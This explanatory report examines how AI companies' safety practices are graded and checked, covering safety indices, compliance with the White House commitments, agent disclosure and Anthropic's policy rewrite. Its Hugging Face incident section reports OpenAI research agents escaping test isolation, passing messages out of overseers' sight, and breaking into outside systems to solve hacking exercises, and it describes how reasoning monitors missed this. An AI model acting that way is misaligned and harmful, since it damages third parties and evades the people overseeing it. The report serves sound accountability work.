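- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its leading models, and whether outsiders took part.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
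- Safety frameworks (4) uses the same four groups as SaferAI.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary codes, incident reporting and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then reviewed the evidence and assigned a letter grade for each domain. Each expert graded only the domains that fitted their expertise, so a grade may reflect fewer than seven opinions.

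The reviewers had grading scales but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one could treat a company's military contracts as decisive when grading current harms while another paid more attention to benchmarks. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. Its scale runs from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
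|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
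| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades are rounded down. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, xAI was 0.05 short of a passing grade, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, its grade in the previous edition. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the C, which fits the way the other grades are rounded.

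Because the panel had evidence of conduct, it could mark a company down for failing to live up to a good policy. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also gave credit for disclosure. Anthropic was the only company to publish both the standing instructions its models receive and a detailed account of how it wants them to behave, and its best score was for information sharing.

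The safety frameworks domain is the most relevant for judging a protocol. Much like SaferAI, the panel complains that companies rarely set numerical thresholds and that few give anyone independent the authority to object. The two findings aren't independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading.

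### Recalculating Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3 for risk assessment, 2.7 for current harms, 2.7 for safety frameworks, 1.3 for existential safety, 3.0 for governance and 3.3 for information sharing, an average of 2.55. The institute reports 2.66 because it averaged the underlying scores, which are more precise than the letters.

Anthropic's grade depends on which categories are counted and how they are weighted, even when its conduct is the same. Without existential safety, its other five letter grades average 2.8, which is a B-. Working back from the reported 2.66 gives about 2.9, which is also a B-. Either way, the finding that no company did better than a C+ would no longer hold. Leaving out information sharing instead would lower Anthropic's average to 2.4, and counting existential safety twice would lower it to 2.37.

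The institute includes existential safety because it regards planning for existential risks as a pressing need, though it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address them. A hospital choosing a supplier of office software might sensibly ignore that domain, while a legislator deciding whether to trust companies to build self-improving systems might want to give it double weight.

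The order of the top three companies is much more robust than the grades. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Before rounding, OpenAI narrowly leads Anthropic in risk assessment, but that domain would need nearly all the weight to put OpenAI first. The order is fragile lower down. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, and leaving out the current harms domain would bring xAI roughly level with both. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, so excluding the domain would require a very good reason.

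A journalist can therefore report with some confidence that Anthropic came first. The C+ grade depends much more on the institute's choices, so a journalist who reports it should at least mention what it was based on.

### Good documents and bad conduct

Scores based on a company's framework can understate or overstate what the company does. Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched for unforeseen dangers in its models, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for this because its framework did not promise to continue the search. They did not want to credit a practice that Anthropic might have abandoned. xAI got 75% for its promises to tell the public about risks, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card.

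Graders disagree partly because they give different weight to promises. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta made more explicit promises about how it would analyse threats and monitor released models, whereas DeepMind often wrote that it "may" do something. AI Lab Watch also counted areas such as safety research, where promises matter less.

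Stelling and colleagues defend grading the text alone. They chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so in their view a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They also note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

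This is a good defence for a regulator, who can enforce only what a company has written down, but a weaker one for a reader who wants to know how dangerous the company's models are. The fines could also make frameworks vaguer, because a company that can be fined for breaking a firm promise has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A falling score might then reflect legal caution more than any change in the laboratory's practices.

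Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that vague language can be useful when a company treats its framework as a working document for learning how to manage new risks. Outsiders, however, need specific promises to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to the company's own learning than to outside accountability, which is a serious limitation for a legislator who hopes to rely on them.

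### Writing to the rubric

Companies can also use a detailed public rubric to work out how to raise their scores. Google DeepMind got 0% or 10% on five governance criteria: a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, internal audit, external audit and a board committee that oversees risk. It could quickly copy the highest-scoring promise that any rival makes on each criterion, without appointing anybody. By SaferAI's weights, its total would then rise by about 7 points to roughly 27%, moving it from fifth place to third.

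If DeepMind then kept those promises, the public would be better off, and encouraging such changes is one of the study's aims. But DeepMind's score would rise by the same amount whether or not it kept them. Stelling and colleagues recognise that grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for the sake of their reputation. Their method also cannot detect a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or an auditor who lacks the necessary skill.

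Broader evidence makes the index harder to game, but not impossible. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose that. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that manages risk badly from one that manages it well and says little.

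Scoring companies on their published promises may count against Chinese companies in particular. Voluntary frameworks are largely an American practice, and a company subject to binding rules has less need to publish promises. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, which allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. But it also found that no binding national rule in China explicitly deals with frontier risks. Chinese law may explain why Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published frameworks, but it is not a substitute for them.

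### The graders' own views

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasons, but a grader who has worked on a framework may find its wording more persuasive than an outsider would. Three of the study's six authors also helped write the paper that supplied the criteria. A company that manages risk well in ways the criteria don't cover would probably lose marks.

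The index has a different problem because it counts a political position as information sharing. One of its ten indicators in that category is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which does make the company more open. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that statement and still be candid about its products.

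Several reviewers are public critics of the industry. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the results, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies were planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. David Krueger, another reviewer, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A third, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

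The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Strong opinions are not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and experts who study these companies almost inevitably form some. Still, a panel with a different outlook might have given higher grades for the same evidence, especially on existential safety, where reviewers have to judge plans for systems that do not exist yet. Such a panel would be less likely to reverse the order of Anthropic and Mistral.

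Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone chose C, or that half chose B and half chose D. The written comments reveal some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation. SaferAI's scores are easier to check, because anyone who disputes one can read the quotation and the reasoning behind it. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers.

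### What first place does not mean

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, noted that press reports had linked technology from Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, yet its B- for current harms was the best grade in that domain.

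The two facts are compatible, because the domain also covers benchmarks, privacy and other incidents, where Anthropic did comparatively well. But in an average, good results in one area can offset very bad ones in another. Someone who cares about military use will learn more from the evidence on that indicator than from the domain grade.

The grades also do not certify a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises readers to use the index to compare how suppliers govern themselves, since it does not establish how safely a particular model performs in use. Direct tests can help show how a model performs. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker, launched in December, that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act autonomously. Models with freely downloadable weights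 did worst. A buyer would want both these results and the company's grade, because a supplier with an excellent framework can still sell a model that behaves badly.

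## Checking whether companies kept their promises

Grading a protocol's text cannot show whether the company kept its promises. Outsiders who look for evidence will often find none, so they need a method that doesn't treat this as a sign of good or bad conduct.

### Turning a promise into a test

An assessor should start by copying the exact wording of the promise, its date, and the models and activities it covers. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, companies promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. The assessor would then check whether, on a chosen date, only those people could access the weights of the company's leading model.

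The next step is to list what would count as evidence for a yes or a no before looking for any, because without a list it is tempting to accept whatever turns up. A published description of access controls for model weights would support a yes, but only weakly, because the company wrote it. An audit confirming those controls would support a yes more strongly. Internal records showing that many other staff could copy the weights would support a no. A general statement that the company takes security seriously would support neither.

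The assessor can then search the company's own documents, followed by court records, press reports, outside tests and statements by former staff. It helps to keep a log of the places searched, because "no evidence" means little if nobody knows how hard the assessor looked. Each promise then gets one of five verdicts. The examples in the table use evidence that four researchers collected for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

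| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did what it promised. | OpenAI described a system that controls which staff can reach model weights. |
| Broken | Evidence shows that it did not. | Amazon promised to publish the results of simulated attacks on its models. It reported carrying out such attacks on Nova, but not the results. |
| No evidence | The search found nothing that settles the question. | The researchers found nothing about an OpenAI programme for detecting insider threats. |
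| Not applicable | The promise does not cover anything the company does. | Anthropic's models did not generate images or audio, so it had none to watermark. |
| Untestable | The wording is too vague for any evidence to settle it. | Companies promised to work on "advancing privacy". |

A company that promised to publish something breaks its promise by not publishing it, but if it promised to do something internally, we can't tell from its silence whether it did.

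Amazon's omission is a breach only if the promise covered Nova, and the companies that signed in July 2023 limited their promises to models more powerful overall than the best then available. Vague promises need a separate rating, because counting them as kept would reward companies for vague drafting.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined a year after the first group. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments. For example, they split public reporting into seven indicators and protecting model weights into three. A company got a point for each indicator its public documents showed it had met.

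The researchers used only what the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator was about a specific model, they assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Some of their criteria were strict. Internal red-teaming, in which a company's staff attack its own system to find weaknesses, counted only if it covered misuse, societal risks and national security. General cloud security did not count as protecting model weights.

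Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

| Company | Signed | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting weights | Public reporting |
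|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
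| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 0% | 100% (by default) | 43% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 33% | 0% | 57% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
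| Average | | 53% | 35% | 23% | 64% |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned them up to two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points, because the researchers counted the forum as a place where companies share information about risks. This explains only a small part of the gap.

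On the commitments not shown in the table, companies averaged 92% for watermarking, 55% for research on societal risks, 53% for information sharing, 35% for work on society's greatest challenges and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

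The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because it scores Palantir differently in each. The researchers judged that Palantir did not develop frontier models and gave it all three points by default, which raises the average to 22.9%. The abstract's 17% counts Palantir as zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, so the abstract's figure is the better guide to the companies that had weights to protect.

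Default points also raised the watermarking scores. Half of the companies did not make models that generate images or audio, but each still got all four points. Together with Palantir's three, that makes 35 points for promises that did not apply. Removing them from both the points scored and the points available would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%. The effect on a single company can be much larger, since seven of Palantir's 14 points were default points.

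Splitting the promises into indicators also changed the meaning of one promise. Companies had promised either to set up rewards for people who report weaknesses in AI systems or to include AI systems in existing reward schemes. The researchers scored the two options separately, so Google and four other companies got half marks for doing one of them. If either option had earned full marks, the average score for this promise would have been 50% instead of 34%.

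### Disclosure is not the same as behaviour

The researchers acknowledge that a company could have kept nearly every promise and still scored badly, because the scores relied on public evidence and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. IBM, for example, scored 0% on protecting model weights, though it seems unlikely that it has no controls on who can copy its models. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

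The scoring made this problem worse, since a zero could mean either that the researchers had found no evidence or that the evidence they found fell short. Their published reasons show which was the case. Adobe, for example, had 19 zeros. The researchers had found nothing relevant for ten of them and insufficient evidence for the other nine, such as internal red-teaming that might not have covered the required risks. Reporting that Adobe broke 19 promises would therefore be wrong.

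The objection is much weaker for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Five published the results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI did both. Some of the others could argue that the promise didn't cover their models, or that publishing would have been irresponsible, an exception the commitments allowed. Even so, the missing reports are much better evidence of broken promises than the scores of zero for protecting model weights.

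Relying on companies' own documents can also make the companies look better than they are. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even if the company contradicted them elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although its use of end-to-end encryption hides child sexual exploitation from detection. The scores show how much evidence each company had offered for its claims, so a company may have behaved better or worse than its score suggests.

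The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to its actions. Such a page gives an assessor specific claims to check, although the company chooses what to put on it.

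### What developers disclose about AI agents

A second study, the AI Agent Index, looked at disclosure without starting from a set of promises. It covers 30 leading AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with limited supervision. A Cambridge-led team recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent as of the end of 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026. The index included only agents that were publicly available and easy to use, from developers worth more than $1 billion.

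The team found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing data for 23. Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

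Only 198 of the 1,350 entries, about 15%, had no public information the team could find, but these gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other systems. For agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 43% for chat agents. Leon Staufer, who led the update, described the contrast between detailed claims about capability and limited evidence of safety as a weaker form of "safety washing".

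Unlike the study of the White House commitments, the index also drew on correspondence with developers, which makes it less likely that the team overlooked a document. But most of the gaps still indicate "no evidence" rather than broken promises. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private, and many of these developers never promised to publish them.

Staufer also pointed out that many developers publish safety information about the underlying model but not about the agent built on it. An agent's behaviour depends partly on its tools, memory and instructions, so an assessor who finds a good system card for the model still has to find out what the company tested. OpenAI later reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models in a hacking test could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the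 software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made this comparison after its models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had made at least two relevant promises. It had told the White House it would test its models for hacking ability and for the effects of letting them use tools. It had also promised in its Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not specify in either promise which internal tests it would monitor.

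The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. The models ran as agents in environments meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Some found ways to exchange messages and get online. In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team fixed the problems it had found and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed.

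By 8 July, the agents had restored their message board. Many were stuck on hacking exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and some began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July, they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. There they obtained limited private data and took control of servers. They also reached a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and accounts on a few other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

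Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when the agents were attacking its internal systems again, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which fits the 19 July alert. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it the week before. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

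### What staff had noticed

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's shorter public summary mentions the May observation but not the June alert, so checking the company's conduct requires reading the full technical report as well.

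OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. That points to a failure to pass on information, for which the company is still responsible. These accounts do not show that executives overruled a staff member who had asked them to stop the tests, so an assessor should not describe the failure as a deliberate decision to ignore a warning.

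OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, slightly overstates this concession. But OpenAI did estimate that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company had such monitors at the time but did not run them on these evaluations.

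The estimate may be too favourable, because during its investigation OpenAI improved its monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitoring might do worse on an attack that its designers haven't already studied.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model that had driven most of the attack and delayed some training. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also wrote that it was clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

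The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, because staff now need a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. It is also easy to test, since an auditor could take every severe alert from the past six months and check how long the activity continued. Other changes, such as training models to give up safely on impossible tasks, are harder to check from outside.

According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well, but an assessor would need to know who now does each task and whether they have the same authority to object.

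### Applying the five verdicts to OpenAI

OpenAI kept its promise to the White House to test for hacking ability, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. OpenAI would still have received full marks that week on a compliance score based on whether it had done such testing.

The promise to halt development is harder to judge. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading. The agents had worked without human direction and combined several previously unknown flaws, which supports their view. But one part of the definition requires attacks on many well-defended critical systems, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face and a few other services qualify.

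OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. It had by then taken the model out of use, so it may have done much of what the rule required without deciding that the rule applied. The right verdict is "no evidence" of a breach rather than a promise kept, with a note that OpenAI has not published a classification.

OpenAI made further promises after the attack. It said on 21 July that it would publish a technical report within weeks, and did so on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings that day, as OpenAI had said they would. OpenAI also promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework. Its August summary does not include the result of that review, but OpenAI had not promised to publish one, so this is another case of "no evidence".

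A law does not automatically settle such disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in February a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Until a regulator or court decides, an assessor should record the claim as an allegation that OpenAI denies.

### What an incident can reveal about a protocol

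An incident can provide evidence that no company would have published voluntarily. The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some of its riskiest tests, and that a warning could reach staff without stopping the work. Both findings would matter even if the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face. The same gaps existed in June, when the agents were already getting online but had not yet caused any known harm outside the company, so someone judging OpenAI by results at the end of that month would have found nothing wrong.

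Harm does not prove that a company broke a promise, because a company can follow a sensible rule and still suffer an attack that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The fair test is whether staff acted properly given what they knew at the time. For the Hugging Face incident, the decision on 27 June is therefore better evidence than the size of the eventual breach. An assessor would want to know what the responders saw, what their instructions were, and whether they had the authority to stop the evaluation.

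The promise that seems most relevant can also change as investigators learn more. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later attributed it to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended. Stronger barriers might be enough to fix a problem that was only about security, but if the models also tend to look for ways around barriers, an assessor has to check the company's promises about training and monitoring as well.

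A single incident is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Lists of known incidents are also a poor way to rank companies, because a company that monitors closely and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither. To compare companies fairly, an assessor would need to know how much of each company's internal testing was monitored, and would have to treat an empty record at an unmonitored company as no evidence either way.

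## Judging a promise that has been changed

An assessor can check a company's conduct only against the wording in force at the time, and the company can change that wording whenever it likes. In the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic finished one round of model tests three days late. It then extended the permitted gap between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be true, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same reason.

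### Learning or retreat

Judging a changed promise starts with comparing the old and new versions clause by clause, because a company's own summary may leave out small changes. For example, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish any new text before it took effect. Version 3.0 allows it to publish on the day the text takes effect, and its announcement of that version doesn't mention the difference.

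The assessor should then find the company's stated reason and ask how much of the change it justifies. If a company learns that a test is unreliable, it has a good reason to replace the test, but it needs a separate reason to drop the safeguard that the test would have triggered.

The new text should also protect people outside the company at least as well as the old one did. One way to check is to take a real model that reached or nearly reached the old threshold and work out what each version would have required of the company.

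A company that loosens a rule just before it would have applied owes a better explanation than one that does so years ahead. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out how well it must protect certain models from theft. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic brought the standard into force later that month, so it never had to meet the broader version. Anthropic did give a reason specific enough for outsiders to dispute. It thought the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a poorly guarded model, and that theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

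OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, reported by Axios, needs the same check because it came as Astra was reaching the Critical level. OpenAI judged Astra by the old definitions, which counts in its favour. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even for a model it never plans to release. An assessor should check whether any new version keeps that requirement and whether Astra would still count as Critical.

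Suspicious timing does not prove that a revision was made in bad faith. A company that finds a faulty rule ought to fix it before anyone has to follow it, so an honest revision may well come just when a self-serving one would.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic never stated its pause commitment in a single clear sentence. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. By May 2025, Anthropic was describing the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

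The 2025 text also contained an explicit promise to pause: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But Anthropic put that standard in place the same month. By 2026, only the broader promise still mattered. It covered more dangerous models and a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved many of the stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

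| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. | Delay only for models that could dramatically speed up research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards. |
| Models that help expert teams build new biological weapons | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4. | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses. |
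| Models that automate AI research | At a lower threshold, a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable. At a higher one, security against theft by states. | One threshold, close to the old higher one. Anthropic promises research projects, monitoring and reports, and recommends security against states to the industry. |
| Reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it releases a model. | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models. |
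| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures. | The same check, plus expert review of risk reports in limited circumstances. |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

Anthropic had also loosened the promise earlier, which a comparison of only these two versions would miss. GovAI notes that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to relax its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The pause was therefore always conditional,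 though the condition was in a footnote.

Many people didn't read it that way. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

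Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change in its announcement. The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might not be able to build some of the stricter safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

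Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds an argument about incentives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very costly pause, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but he thinks people will write more honest risk reports if an alarming conclusion does not automatically stop the company's work.

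### Weighing the change

These reasons support different parts of the rewrite. Anthropic learned from experience that the tests were ambiguous, and this justifies a new way of assessing risk. It also discovered the pressure on staff, but it could have dealt with that by letting someone independent decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Only the argument about rivals directly supports dropping the pause, and that argument was not new. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies already discussed what a cautious developer should do if others rushed ahead. Karnofsky himself writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent realisation.

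Outsiders now get more information but a weaker promise of protection. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could give a team of ordinary biologists the abilities of a state weapons programme. Under the old text, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards before releasing the model. Under version 3.0, it has to apply protections like its current ones, make policy recommendations and report the risk. The remaining promises to delay would not apply unless the model could also dramatically speed up research. GovAI argues that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would not cause the same public reaction as a pause.

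The evidence on timing is mixed. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. However, crossing it would not have stopped the company, because the required security standard was already in place. Crossing it would also have required the written case about misaligned models, and Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

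Anthropic changed the rule before it applied, but Karnofsky says that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds, the ones that could have forced a pause, within two years. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. He argues that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse and might have encouraged other companies to race.

On this evidence, the new reports resulted from learning, while dropping the pause commitment was a retreat, though Anthropic explained it openly. GovAI's researchers view the change more favourably. They disliked it at first, but came to think that admitting to a limit was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep, or using the old escape clause while insisting that its own models added little risk. Even so, they point out that Anthropic could have made further promises without waiting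 for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

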